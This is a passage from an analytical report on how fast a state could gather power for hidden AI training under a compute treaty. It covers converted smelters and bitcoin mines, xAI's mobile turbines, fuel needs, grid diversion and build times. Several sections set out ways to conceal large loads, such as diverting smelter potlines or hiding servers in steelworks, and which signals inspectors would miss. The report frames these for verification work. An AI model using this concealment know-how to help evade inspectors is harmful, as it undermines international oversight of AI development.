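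Alcoa had sold two other smelters in 2021. A venture that planned a data center campus bought Eastalco in Maryland, closed since 2010, for $100 million. Rockdale in Texas sold for $240 million, and the bitcoin miner Riot Platforms later bought 200 acres of the site outright. Riot has since leased data center space there to the chip designer AMD, with an option to expand to 200 MW of IT power.

Bitcoin mines are quicker to convert than smelters because they already have transformers and distribution equipment sized for rows of computers. The example with the clearest dates is Lake Mariner, TeraWulf's mining campus in New York, where the company has added AI buildings in stages. TeraWulf announced leases there with the cloud company Fluidstack in August 2025. The first of the buildings, CB3, began earning rent on July 13, 2026. Two of the four halls in the next, CB4, had live equipment by early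 November, and the other two were due by the end of the year. TeraWulf expects CB5 to follow by the end of March 2027.

| Project | What the site had at the start | Time to operation | Capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lake Mariner, CB3 | working bitcoin mine | 11 months from lease | part of 102 MW of IT power now leased and running |
| Lake Mariner, CB4 | working bitcoin mine | 15 to 16 months from lease | 168 MW of IT power |
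| Lake Mariner, CB5 | working bitcoin mine | 19 months from lease (planned) | 168 MW of IT power |
| Hawesville | idle smelter with live substation | 19 to 23 months from purchase for first power (planned) | 482 MW of facility power |
| Muskie | industrial park | 26 to 31 months from announcement (planned) | first 500 MW |

Judging by the bitcoin mines, a site that already has power and crews could probably bring its first tens of megawatts online in about a year, and a few hundred in a year and a half. But these are commercial schedules, and TeraWulf put up three buildings partly in sequence. A state with more workers could put them up at the same time.

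### Idle plants and working plants

A state that converts an idle smelter loses no metal production, but it gains only a grid connection, because the power stations that once supplied the smelter usually supply other customers by then. According to TeraWulf's energy plan, Big Rivers will supply Hawesville with power bought on the regional wholesale market and none from its own generation. The former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky, is an extreme case. It once used more than 3 GW, according to AlCircle's *Kentucky's former aluminium smelter and uranium plant find new role*, and much of its electrical infrastructure remains. Even so, the US Department of Energy plans new gas-fired plants alongside the 1.8 GW data center it wants to build there.

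Idle plants are also poor places to hide new capacity. There are few of them, the owners and utilities know where they are, and a site that has used almost no electricity for years can't start drawing 400 MW without the grid operator noticing. The operator might be part of the scheme, but foreign inspectors could still list and visit every closed smelter.

A working smelter has both power lines and generation, and its neighbors expect it to use a lot of power at all hours. If the operator shuts one potline and uses its electricity to run chips, the site's metered power use hardly changes. But the smelter makes less aluminum, because a pot's output is proportional to the current passing through it. The Tiwai Point smelter in New Zealand, for example, makes less metal when it cuts its power use in dry seasons.

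Rearranging the smelter formula gives the loss:

lost tonnes a year = diverted MW × 8,760 ÷ MWh per tonne.

A Chinese smelter that diverts 100 MW would produce about 63,000 fewer tonnes of aluminum a year, at 14 MWh per tonne. That is 0.14 percent of the country's capacity, far too little to show in national statistics. An American smelter, at 15.5 MWh per tonne, would lose about 57,000 tonnes, or 8 percent of what the whole country made in 2024. Diverting a gigawatt would take away production equal to 1.4 percent of China's capacity or 84 percent of American output. A large diversion would therefore show up in national production and trade figures in the United States, but inspectors in China would need figures for each plant.

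The signal is much stronger at a single plant. A 600,000-tonne smelter that diverts 100 MW loses about a tenth of its output. It also takes in less alumina, since each tonne of metal requires nearly two tonnes of it, and deliveries by ship or rail are hard to fake for long. The stopped potline goes cold, which may show in thermal images of the roof, while new cooling equipment nearby releases warm air or water. The workforce may also shrink. The Hawesville smelter employed about 600 people, while the data center replacing it will have about 95 TeraWulf workers, plus Anthropic's own staff.

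Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation or fail to appear when power is diverted. Smelters cut production when prices fall, equipment fails or the grid runs short, so a drop in output justifies an inspection but doesn't prove a violation. A training run that used 100 MW for three months would reduce output by about 16,000 tonnes of metal, which a large producer could replace from its warehouses. It could also substitute remelted scrap, since recycling furnaces mostly burn gas and use little electricity. Inspectors would have to check that the metal leaving the plant had come from its pots.

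Power freed by greater efficiency is harder to detect. A smelter that replaces old pots with better ones can make the same amount of metal with less power and use the rest for something else. At a plant that makes 600,000 tonnes a year, every MWh saved per tonne frees 68 MW. An upgrade from 15.5 to 13.5 MWh per tonne would free 137 MW, enough for about 80,000 H100s at Hawesville's ratio of facility to IT power. The site's total electricity use and metal output could stay the same, so an inspector would have to measure the current and voltage of the potlines to detect the change.

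Plants running at part of their capacity combine some of the advantages of both kinds. Plautz reports that the US Geological Survey counted six American smelters in 2025, only two of which ran at full capacity. (S&P Global counts four active smelters, presumably because it leaves out those that had stopped altogether.) A partly idle plant has spare capacity on its power connection, which the state could use for chips without producing less metal than the year before. The state would still have to find the extra generation, and the site's electricity use would rise while its metal output stayed flat. An inspector who tracked both figures should notice the change, but would miss it by checking only whether the plant's power use was normal for its size.

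### Hiding a data center in a steelworks

Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that China could hide an AI data center in a steelworks. He said roughly that if Xi Jinping became convinced that AI improves with scale, China could gather its chips in one place, build the substations for them and put the data center in a factory that already draws power to make steel. People have since cited the remark in online arguments about whether a government could keep a large AI project secret. Patel made it in passing, without a detailed estimate, but ordinary figures for steelmaking can be used to test it.

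Melting scrap steel in an electric arc furnace takes around 0.45 MWh per tonne, about a thirtieth of what aluminum needs, so a mill that makes 2 million tonnes a year averages only about 100 MW. The mill's load also rises and falls sharply with each batch, so its meter record would become smooth if a data center replaced the furnace.

Most Chinese steel comes from blast furnaces, which burn coal products. A steelworks of this type also uses roughly 0.45 MWh of electricity per tonne for rolling mills, fans and oxygen plants, so a site that makes 10 million tonnes a year averages about 510 MW. Much of this electricity comes from generators that burn the furnaces' waste gas. If the steelworks cut production to free up power, it would have less gas to burn, so it would gain less power than it stopped using. The state would do better to keep making steel and run the data center on additional power.

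An extra 100 MW, enough for about 59,000 H100s, would raise such a site's electricity use by a fifth, from 0.45 to 0.54 MWh per tonne of steel. An inspector with both numbers might well ask about the increase, but steelworks differ in how much they process their steel before selling it, so the ratio alone would not show whether the extra power was going to AI chips. Patel is probably right about power on that scale, at least at the largest steelworks. A gigawatt would nearly triple the site's consumption, and no plausible change in steelmaking would explain that. Extra capacity would be easier to hide at a large smelter, because its load is already flat and it uses about twice as much power as the steelworks.

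Patel's version also involves building new substations, so the state would still have to wait for transformers unless it had some in storage. Existing factory buildings could hide the servers and save some construction time. The cooling equipment has to release heat outdoors, and at 100 MW it would take up a lot of space.

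## Mobile turbines and engines

A state with no spare grid power can bring in generators on trailers, and this is probably the fastest way to add a few hundred megawatts. The AI company xAI placed about 400 MW of gas turbines on one site in Mississippi within a month, starting about two weeks after it bought the land. Moving this fast requires finding turbines that already exist, because newly ordered ones can take years to arrive. Above a few tens of megawatts, it also requires a gas pipeline.

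### The machines

A mobile gas turbine is a small industrial turbine or a converted aircraft engine, called an aeroderivative, mounted on trailers with its generator. GE Vernova's LM2500 and LM6000 come from the CF6 family of jet engines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jet engine shortages threaten AI data center expansion*, and an LM6000 can go from a cold start to 50 MW in under ten minutes. ProEnergy, which rebuilds used airliner engines into 48 MW trailer units, can have one running less than 30 days after it arrives on site.

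Other portable generators are smaller or more efficient. The figures below are typical, and efficiency means the share of the fuel's energy that becomes electricity.

| Equipment | Size of one unit | Efficiency | Main drawback for a hidden site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trailer-mounted turbine | 16 to 50 MW | 33 to 40% | loud, hot exhaust, high gas use |
| Diesel engine | 1 to 3 MW | about 40% | constant fuel deliveries |
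| Gas engine | 1 to 20 MW | 40 to 50% | many units to install |
| Fuel cell | a few hundred kW per module | 50 to 60% | expensive, few makers |
| Power ship | 30 to nearly 500 MW | 40 to 45% | has to moor in plain view |

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity without burning it, so they are quiet and have no tall hot stacks. They would suit a concealed build-up if a state could get enough of them. A power ship is a floating power station that plugs into a coastal grid and can start supplying power within weeks of arriving, but it is visible in satellite images.

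Mobile generators can also let a state avoid waiting for large transformers. Many produce power at around 13.8 kilovolts, close to the voltage a data center uses to distribute power on site, so a generator next to the data halls needs only switchgear and small transformers.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI announced in June 2024 that it would build Colossus, a data center for training its chatbot Grok, in a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. It installed its own turbines because that was faster than waiting for the local grid, according to The Atlantic's *Inside the Dirty, Dystopian World of AI Data Centers* (2026), and the site was running by early September. The company argued that it needed no air permit for turbines that would stay less than a year. In January 2025 it applied to run 15 of them permanently. At 16.5 MW each, those could produce about 247 MW.

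For its second data center, Colossus 2, xAI used the same method on a larger scale. An affiliate bought the site of a former Duke power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, on July 16, 2025. The first three turbines arrived on August 1. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) lists every mobile turbine on the site with its size and arrival date, which makes Southaven the best-documented case of fast private generation for AI. Adding up the entries gives this schedule:

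| Arrival dates | Turbines added | Rated capacity added | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 1–29, 2025 | 18 | 405 MW | 405 MW |
| November 30, 2025 – January 6, 2026 | 9 | 170 MW | 576 MW |
| March 24 – May 9, 2026 | 31 | 885 MW | 1,461 MW |
| June 9 – July 15, 2026 | 11 | 315 MW | 1,776 MW |

Rated capacity slightly overstates useful power. According to the order, the first 18 turbines are expected to produce 364 MW under local conditions, and all 69 about 1,700 MW. At Hawesville's ratio of facility to IT power, 364 MW is enough for about 215,000 H100s.

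Turbines also take time to start operating after they arrive. A consultant for xAI told the state in early November that the August turbines were operating, so setup took ten weeks at most. Part of that time was spent on emission controls, which a government in a hurry could leave out. In December the consultant said that nine new turbines would stay off until their controls were ready, according to *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), a letter from the NAACP, a civil rights organization.

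The schedule also starts too late to measure breakout time, because xAI must have found and contracted for the machines before they arrived. xAI may not have needed new turbines at first. Dozens of temporary turbines left Memphis at around the time similar machines began appearing in Mississippi, according to a lawyer quoted in Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. That might be the most worrying part for a treaty, since it suggests that a company can move a few hundred megawatts of generation from a known site to a new one within weeks.

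The mobile units were supposed to supply power until permanent turbines were ready. In March 2026 Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines for Southaven, totaling about 1.2 GW, but supply problems delayed some of them. The July order lets 13 of the older mobile units stay past their one-year limit, until the end of 2026, and bars xAI from bringing in more. The newest mobile units can stay until July 2027.

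Colossus 2 now has a grid connection too. Musk said on November 29 that a 500-kilovolt link to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility, would add almost 1 GW. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) noted that TVA had given no figure and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW. The link came nearly 21 months after xAI bought the data center's site, and by then the company had been training models there for most of a year. Musk's numbers need checking, since in January 2026 he called Colossus 2 the first gigawatt training cluster when the turbines at Southaven could produce about half a gigawatt.

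xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026, is still expanding. It has bought an 810,000-square-foot warehouse in Southaven for a third data center, Macrohardrr, and in late July Musk announced a fourth, Minihard, in Memphis. Musk expected Macrohardrr to bring the company's training capacity in the area to almost 2 GW.

### How outsiders found and counted them

Residents saw the turbines in Memphis during the summer of 2024. According to *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center, the nonprofit law firm asked the county for the site's permits on August 1 and learned that there were none. The center did not find out how many turbines there were until April 9, 2025, when it and SouthWings, a group of volunteer pilots, photographed the site from the air and counted 35, more than twice the number in xAI's permit application.

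Memphis's mayor then said that only 15 of the 35 were running. Because an ordinary photograph could not show which turbines were running, the center arranged a second flight on April 24 with a thermal camera, which shows how hot surfaces are. More than 30 of the turbines were giving off heat. In June the center threatened to sue on the NAACP's behalf. The county approved the 15 permanent turbines on July 2, one day after a satellite image still showed at least 24 on the site, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). xAI later removed the ones without permits.

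In Southaven the public had its first hint in November 2025, when neighbors complained about the noise. The turbines had been there for three months, and state regulators had known about them from the start without announcing it. A SouthWings flight on October 31 had photographed 18 turbines, and its thermal images showed at least nine running. The later inventory makes it possible to check each outside count against the number that had really arrived:

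| Date | Reported count | Arrived by that date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 31, 2025 | 18, from aerial photographs | 18 |
| February 9, 2026 | at least 27, from overhead images | 27 |
| May 6, 2026 | 33, in the NAACP's request for an injunction | 54 |
| mid-May 2026 | 46, from the state regulator | at least 58 |
| July 2026 | 69, from the state regulator | 69 |

The overhead images were accurate on the day they were taken, but the spring counts went out of date because xAI was adding turbines faster than outsiders were checking. The NAACP's count of 33 turbines was roughly correct for the end of March, but about 20 more had arrived by the time it reached the court. Canary Media's *Elon Musk’s xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers* reported the regulator's correction to 46, which also seems to have been out of date. To know the capacity of such a site to within 100 MW,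 an inspector would have needed new images about every five days during that period.

xAI had put up a fence with privacy fabric and a $7 million sound wall, but it was working between two neighborhoods in a country where anyone can hire a plane and request state records. A government could choose a remote site and close the airspace. It could not do much about satellites, or about the heat.

A government would also avoid the legal trouble that xAI faced, though xAI's turbines kept running throughout. The NAACP sued in April 2026, and in October a federal court refused to dismiss the case, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. The US Justice Department had asked for the dismissal, arguing that shutting down Colossus 2's power would threaten national security.

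### Other projects and national programs

xAI is not the only buyer. Crusoe, a developer working on OpenAI's Stargate data centers, ordered 29 of GE Vernova's LM2500XPRESS turbines, or roughly 1 GW, and ProEnergy has delivered more than 1 GW to just two data center customers. In Abilene, Texas, Crusoe is also building a campus for Microsoft with 900 MW of its own generation. Occam Edge, in *Dark Gigawatts*, a July 2026 newsletter for investors, counted twelve American projects that rely mainly on on-site generation, with about 10.6 GW announced between them. Most were not yet operating.

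Governments have used the same machines in emergencies. After summer blackouts, Egypt arranged for General Electric to supply 46 turbines with about 2.6 GW in time for the summer of 2015. Only 34 of them were aeroderivative units, which at 30 MW each would come to about 1 GW, and 12 larger turbines supplied the rest. Egypt also had the advantage of buying years before the present shortage. Mobile units can last. In Puerto Rico, trailer-mounted TM2500s still serve the grid under a federal emergency program that began after Hurricane Maria in 2017, according to Occam Edge.

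Neither program was secret, and both fed power into an existing grid. But the Egyptian case suggests that a middle-income country that made no mobile turbines could add around a gigawatt of them within a year. xAI has since gathered more than that in a much tighter market.

### Load swings and spare units

AI training strains small power systems. Thousands of chips compute together and then pause together to exchange results, so the site's demand can drop by tens of megawatts in under a second and rise again just as quickly. This swing barely affects a national grid, but it can falsely trigger the fault protection on a row of generators with no grid connection and shut them down. Occam Edge cites a study by the equipment maker Vertiv in which load changes had to stay near 1 percent per second to avoid this.

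Batteries fill the gap. Suppose a 100 MW site suddenly drops to 40 MW, and its generators can change their output by only 1 MW per second. They need 60 seconds to catch up, and meanwhile the battery has to absorb the surplus, which starts at 60 MW and falls steadily to zero:

½ × 60 MW × 60 s = 1,800 megajoules, or 0.5 MWh.

That is very little energy for a large battery. The battery mainly needs a high power rating, and factories mass-produce suitable containerized units, so batteries are unlikely to delay a state. An operator can also keep the load flat by giving the chips pointless work during the pauses, though this wastes power. Nvidia's newest racks include some energy storage, which cut the peak demand of one test rack by up to 30 percent.

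xAI has gone well beyond the minimum. A satellite image from July 2026 showed 720 Tesla Megapacks at its Memphis hub, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center*. If each holds about 4 MWh, together they could supply 1 GW for nearly three hours, long enough to cover the failure of several turbines as well as load swings.

Generators break down and need maintenance, so a site needs more of them than its load requires. If a 100 MW site uses 25 MW turbines, and each is out of service 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, a site with four turbines is short of power about 19 percent of the time. A fifth turbine reduces that to 2 percent and a sixth to 0.2 percent. Larger fleets need proportionally fewer spares. A gigawatt site that needs 40 working turbines would be short less than 1 percent of the time with six extra. Crusoe's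 Microsoft campus has 1.34 MW of generation for each megawatt of critical computing load, though some of the margin has to run the cooling.

Hot weather reduces turbine output further. Makers rate turbines at 15°C, and Occam Edge estimates that an aeroderivative fleet loses about a quarter of its output on a 45°C afternoon, when cooling needs the most power. A Gulf state would therefore want perhaps a third more turbines than their ratings suggest, before counting spares. A cheating state could do without some of this extra capacity, because if a turbine fails, the operator can switch off a few thousand chips and resume from the last saved copy of the model, which delays the training run but doesn't ruin it.

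### Fuel

A generator needs fuel energy equal to its electrical output divided by its efficiency. At 36 percent, a reasonable figure for a mobile turbine, 100 MW of electricity takes

100 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 278 MW of fuel.

The site uses about 6,670 MWh of fuel energy a day. Diesel contains roughly 10 kWh per liter, so the site burns about 667,000 liters a day, or about 22 tankers of 30,000 liters. A three-month training run would take 60 million liters and 2,000 tanker trips. More efficient engines help only a little, since at 42 percent efficiency the site still needs 19 tankers a day.

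| Site | Diesel a day | Tankers a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 MW | 67,000 liters | 2 |
| 100 MW | 667,000 liters | 22 |
| 1 GW | 6.7 million liters | 222 |

Two tankers a day would look normal at many factories and depots, but 22 would be conspicuous almost anywhere except a port, a refinery or a large military base. With 222 tankers a day, one would arrive every six or seven minutes, day and night. A state could fill storage tanks in advance, but a 30-day reserve for 100 MW is 20 million liters, and tanks of that size are easy to see. Diesel is therefore practical mainly for small hidden sites and short interruptions.

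Generators fed by a gas pipeline don't need fuel trucks. Producing the same 100 MW takes about 630,000 cubic meters of gas a day, which arrives underground. The pipeline operator's meter still records the gas, but in many countries the state owns the operator.

Running turbines on pipeline gas leaves the state with far fewer possible sites, because it needs a place beside a large pipeline with spare capacity. Building a new branch line would take months of visible digging. Former gas-fired power stations are an obvious choice, and inspectors can list them. xAI picked an old power plant site for Southaven. Inspectors would also have to consider factories that already use a lot of gas. An ammonia plant that makes 2,000 tonnes a day at 33 gigajoules per tonne uses enough gas to generate about 275 MW at 36 percent efficiency. If the plant cut production and sent the gas to turbines, its gas meter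 would show nothing unusual, just as the electricity meter wouldn't at a smelter that shut one potline and diverted the power, so inspectors would have to look for the drop in ammonia output.

Mobile turbines also waste fuel. Scientific American reports that combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat to generate more electricity, are about 1.5 times as efficient. A state that cared only about speed could accept the waste, but burning the extra gas would also give off more heat that a thermal camera can see.

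### How much a state could gather

New mobile turbines are nearly as hard to get as heavy-duty ones. By late 2025, manufacturers were scheduling many new orders for 2028–2030, according to Tom's Hardware, and one developer had reportedly paid $25 million to reserve a place. Some of the article's evidence concerns large turbines, but xAI's smaller permanent units, which average about 30 MW each, have also been delayed. As with heavy-duty turbines, state priority would shorten the wait for a production slot but not the manufacturing time.

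In the first year, a state would depend mostly on machines already built. xAI's spring deliveries, 885 MW in under seven weeks, are probably close to the best a rich buyer can do on the open market, but a government with the power to requisition machines could do better. Southaven's fleet, Crusoe's order and ProEnergy's deliveries total nearly 4 GW, all built or on order for American data centers, although some of Crusoe's turbines may not have arrived yet.

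Backup diesel generators are another possible source of power. A large data center usually has enough of them to carry its whole load, so a country that closed 5 GW of data centers under a treaty might have around 5 GW of idle generators. Manufacturers rate most of them for limited hours during a power cut, and running them all day would wear them out quickly. The need for fuel deliveries would also limit each hidden site to perhaps 10 or 20 MW.

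These figures support a rough guess for a large, wealthy state in 2026. The rows overlap because some rented and requisitioned turbines would come from the same stock. The times exclude any wait for data halls or chips.

| Source | Within three months | Within a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rented and second-hand turbines | up to 1 GW | 1 to 2 GW |
| Turbines requisitioned from existing sites | 1 to 2 GW | 2 to 4 GW |
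| Idle backup diesels, spread over many sites | a few hundred MW | about 1 GW |
| New turbines with state priority | almost none | a few hundred MW |

The estimate fits the United States best, since most of the known fleets are there. China would probably rely less on aeroderivative turbines and more on its own engines and its grid. A small state that had to rent from foreign companies might add 100 or 200 MW, and the owners would know where their machines had gone.

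A power cap would leave many mobile turbines idle, and their owners would want to rent them out. Treaty members could keep a register of mobile turbines above, say, 10 MW and check where each one is. There are few enough to track this way, since all of Southaven's 1,776 MW came from 69 machines.

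## Diverting grid power and building new supply by state order

A national grid carries far more power than any collection of trailer-mounted turbines. A government can divert some of it to hidden chips by drawing on spare capacity, rationing other customers or connecting a data center directly to a power plant. It can also order new plants, lines and substations. Diversion can free a gigawatt within days, although delivering it to a site without a substation may take another year. Large new plants take roughly two years to build at the fastest, and often five or more in the United States.

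### Freeing generation that already exists

Grids have spare capacity most of the time because engineers size them for the few hours of highest demand. The United States uses about 500 GW on average but over 750 GW on the hottest summer afternoons. Planners also keep a margin above the peak in case plants fail:

reserve margin = (available capacity − peak demand) ÷ peak demand.

A country with 58 GW of available capacity and a peak demand of 50 GW has a reserve margin of 16 percent. If it adds a data center that draws 1 GW, the margin falls to 7 ÷ 51, or about 14 percent. The grid operator would be unhappy with the change, but most customers wouldn't notice it. If the data center shuts down for the few hours a year when the grid is most strained, the margin at the peak doesn't fall, and the training run loses less than a day.

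A state with no spare generating capacity can free up power by rationing it. In August 2022, a drought cut hydropower in the Chinese province of Sichuan, and the authorities ordered factories in 19 of its 21 cities and prefectures to close for six days, then extended the order. The next month, neighboring Yunnan told its aluminum smelters to cut their power use by at least 10 percent. Yunnan's smelters could then make about 5 million tonnes a year, which takes about 8 GW at 14 MWh per tonne, so each 10 percent cut freed about 800 MW. Both provinces needed the power to cover a shortage, but the orders took effect within days, and a government could issue similar orders by falsely claiming a shortage.

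Rationing power to millions of homes is as quick as cutting off a few large factories but much more conspicuous, so a state that wanted secrecy would choose the factories. South Africa's utility, Eskom, for example, cuts demand in stages of 1,000 MW and publishes a timetable so that people know when their power will go out.

A state could also delay the closure of old power plants. The think tank IFP counts 74 American coal plants, totaling 35 GW, that are due to retire by the end of 2029 and could keep running. They average about 470 MW, close to the size of the Hawesville connection, and each has its own substation and lines. In May 2025, about a week before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the Department of Energy used an emergency authority to keep it open.

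A state can also put the data center beside a working power plant and take electricity before it reaches the public grid. Amazon has a campus planned for up to 960 MW next to the 2.5 GW Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Large generators produce power at around 20 kilovolts, so a modest connection at the generator, like one to a mobile turbine, might not need a large transformer. The plant then sends less power to the grid while burning the same amount of fuel. An inspector could find the gap by comparing fuel use with metered output, after allowing for the plant's own pumps and fans. At a 2 GW coal plant, this equipment uses perhaps 100 to 160 MW, so a hidden 100 MW load would nearly double the plant's apparent use of its own electricity.

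Direct connections between power plants and data centers are becoming normal in China, so they are weaker evidence of cheating. Zhao, Fan and Han describe a policy of "computing and power synergy" in *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*, along with a 500 MW solar plant that the state-owned utility Datang opened in a cloud computing hub in Ningxia. Investors took it for the country's first large project to supply computing directly with green power. A solar plant there produces about a sixth of its rated output on average, or some 85 MW, and nothing at night, so the hub still needs the grid. Once a plant and a data center share a lawful connection, inspectors have to measure how much power flows through it.

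### Getting the power to the site

Freeing a gigawatt somewhere in the country doesn't put it at the data center. The lines into the site have to be able to carry it, and a line's capacity depends on its voltage and current:

power ≈ √3 × voltage × current.

A 220-kilovolt circuit that can safely carry 1,000 amperes delivers about 380 MW. Grid operators normally load their lines so that any one can fail without customers losing power. Under that rule, a site with two such circuits can count on only 380 MW. A government that ignored the rule could draw up to 760 MW at once, if the grid behind the lines and the transformers at the site could supply it, but one lightning strike might then halt the training run for a while. Inspectors who record only a connection's contracted capacity could therefore underestimate the available power by a factor of two.

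The substation is the harder limit because it contains large transformers, which take about a year to get even when a state puts its own order first. A state can free the generation in a week, but diversion is much faster than construction only if the site already has a suitable substation.

### Ordinary building times

New supply takes years for two reasons, and a state order removes only one. The table gives rough typical times, excluding the wait for turbines and transformers.

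| Project | US permits and grid queue | US construction | China approvals | China construction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large substation | 1 to 3 years | 1 to 1.5 years | under a year | about a year |
| Long high-voltage line | 5 to 10 years or more | 2 to 3 years | 1 to 2 years | 1.5 to 2 years |
| Large gas plant | 2 to 5 years | 2 to 3 years | under a year | 1.5 to 2 years |
| Coal plant | no recent example | 4 to 5 years when last built | under a year | 2 to 2.5 years |

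Permitting accounts for most of the difference between the two countries. IFP says that permits for American plants and lines can take years and make the schedule hard to predict. SunZia, a 550-mile line from New Mexico to Arizona, is an extreme case. Its developers proposed it in 2006, got final federal approval in 2023 and built it in less than three years. A president with emergency powers and a compliant Congress could have had it built before 2010.

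The two countries differ less in construction time, which is the part that matters for breakout time. A government could skip permits, lawsuits and environmental reviews, but it would still have to pour foundations, erect boilers and string cable. On these figures, building a substation should take about a year and a large power plant about two in either country. American crews have less recent practice, especially with coal, so the United States would probably be slower at first.

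### The fastest builds on record

| Project | Size | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Powerhouse for the K-25 uranium plant, Oak Ridge, Tennessee, 1943–44 | 238 MW | about 10 months to first power |
| Qinghai–Henan transmission line, China, 2018–20 | 8 GW over nearly 1,600 km | 20 months to first power |
| Sahiwal coal plant, Pakistan, 2015–17 | 1.32 GW | 22 months |
| Siemens gas plants, Egypt, 2015–18 | 14.4 GW at three sites | 27.5 months by Siemens's count, 37 from contract to opening |

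The Egyptian project is the usual example of how quickly a determined government can add power. Siemens and two Egyptian partners built three nearly identical plants of 4.8 GW each, with 24 large gas turbines in all. Siemens advertises a time of 27.5 months, but 37 months passed between the contract signing in June 2015 and the official opening in July 2018. The longer figure is the right one for breakout time, which is counted from the state's decision to build. But it overstates the wait for a smaller project, because the first turbines were already supplying about 4.8 GW by March 2017, 21 months after the signing.

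Egypt bought its turbines from a manufacturer that was short of work. Today, a buyer who wanted 24 heavy-duty turbines would have to wait about five years or take them from other customers, so a government could match Egypt's schedule mainly if it makes turbines or has many on order.

K-25 is probably the closest precedent for a cheating state. The US Army built its powerhouse for a secret program, in a closed town, with the highest priority for materials. The Army took about ten months to get first power from the plant, which could run about 140,000 H100s at Hawesville's ratio of facility to IT power. Modern plants are more complicated, but the case suggests that a government that treats the project as a war measure could add a couple of hundred megawatts within a year.

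China builds power stations so fast that it may not need a crash program. It added roughly 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024 and well over 500 GW in 2025, or about 10 GW a week. The United States adds about 50 GW a year. About four-fifths of China's additions were wind and solar, which can't run a data center alone. Microsoft's planned 250 MW solar project for its data center at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, for example, will match some of the site's gas power but won't supply the site itself, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. But more than 80 GW of what China added in 2025 was thermal, mostly coal. A hidden gigawatt would be little more than 1 percent of that, so Beijing could divert one or two nearly finished units from the grid. Zhao and colleagues contrast China's steady grid investment with two decades of flat investment in the United States, which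 means China also has the crews and factories to build the power lines.

### Epoch AI's American national project

The most careful public estimate of what a state could power is for an open project. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) imagined that the US government pooled the country's private AI chips and spent about as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. That share is 0.4 to 0.8 percent, or $122 billion to $244 billion a year. By extrapolating Nvidia's sales, they estimated that the project could have 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, enough for a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's.

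Berg and Ho estimated that these chips would need 7.4 GW, more than New York City uses on average. They assumed a PUE of 1.1, a utilization of 0.4 and chips that become 40 percent more energy-efficient every year. At full power, 27 million actual H100s would take 38 GW. Multiplying by the utilization reduces that to 15 GW, and about two years of efficiency gains halve it again. The utilization step is more doubtful, because Berg and Ho use the same 0.4 for the share of the chips' theoretical computing speed that a training run achieves, and a chip working at that rate can still draw most of its rated power. Without the utilization factor, the project would need about 18.5 GW. A cheating state's hidden chips might also be older than the assumed average, and so need more power for the same computing.

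Past power plants above 3 GW took around five years to build, according to an earlier Epoch AI report. That would rule out 2027, but Berg and Ho think government backing would change that in two ways.

One option is to take over power plants that developers are already building. American developers planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, none of which was in their plans in 2021. The government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first and concentrate the equipment in one region. Berg and Ho estimate that the generating capacity would cost about $8 billion. That is small compared with the cost of the chips, so the government could pay a large premium for speed.

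The other option is to supplement the power at a site already under way with power from existing plants nearby. The sites considered are Abilene, Texas, with 3.4 GW planned, and Homer City, Pennsylvania, with 4.5 GW.

| Site | Power still needed for 7.4 GW | Share of the state's capacity | Examples of plants to draw on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abilene, Texas | 4.0 GW | about 2.6% of 155 GW | Comanche Peak nuclear, 2.2 GW, 128 miles by road |
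| Homer City, Pennsylvania | 2.9 GW | about 6% of 48 GW | Conemaugh coal, 1.9 GW, 32 miles by road |

Berg and Ho expect residents to barely notice the diversion, because the grid would spread the loss over a wide region. They conclude that chips would be a tighter limit than power.

Both methods are forms of diversion, since nobody builds a 7.4 GW plant from nothing in 30 months. The government takes turbines that other customers ordered years before, or electricity that other customers now use. The five-year precedent doesn't apply because most of the five years had already passed. The argument that the state could find enough generation is persuasive for 7.4 GW, but at 18.5 GW the gas plants due in 2027 would cover less than half of the need. The argument that the power could be delivered is weaker, even for 7.4 GW. Comanche Peak's output may be a tiny share of Texas's capacity, but it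 would have to reach Abilene over lines that might be full, and Berg and Ho don't calculate whether they are. Homer City seems safer because it is the site of a former coal plant, with its own grid connections and a 1.9 GW power plant nearby.

Berg and Ho say the Defense Production Act can be used to requisition means of generating energy, but Congress let the Act's requisition powers lapse in the 1950s. The Act's power to allocate materials and facilities, or the emergency powers used at Campbell, might achieve much the same result.

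### What secrecy would cost

Berg and Ho deliberately left open how secret their project would be, but much of its speed depends on being public. Priority orders go to hundreds of suppliers, and a 7.4 GW campus would be one of the largest construction sites in the world. Hawesville needs 800 to 1,000 construction workers for 482 MW. At that rate, building 7.4 GW at once would take 12,000 to 15,000 workers, not counting those at the power plants.

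The alternative is to scatter the capacity over, for example, 74 sites of 100 MW. If each site takes 15 months and the state builds only 20 at a time to avoid being noticed, it needs four rounds, or 60 months. Without that limit, it could in principle finish all 74 in 15 months. A 1 GW project needs only ten sites, which fit into one round, so secrecy delays it only by whatever time it adds at each site. These numbers are invented, but in general secrecy probably adds little time to a project of a few hundred megawatts and a great deal to one of several gigawatts.

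Berg and Ho's comparison with the Manhattan Project is a reason to be cautious about even the smaller figure. The project kept Oak Ridge out of the newspapers for nearly three years, but Soviet intelligence had sources inside it.

### Reactors built for ships

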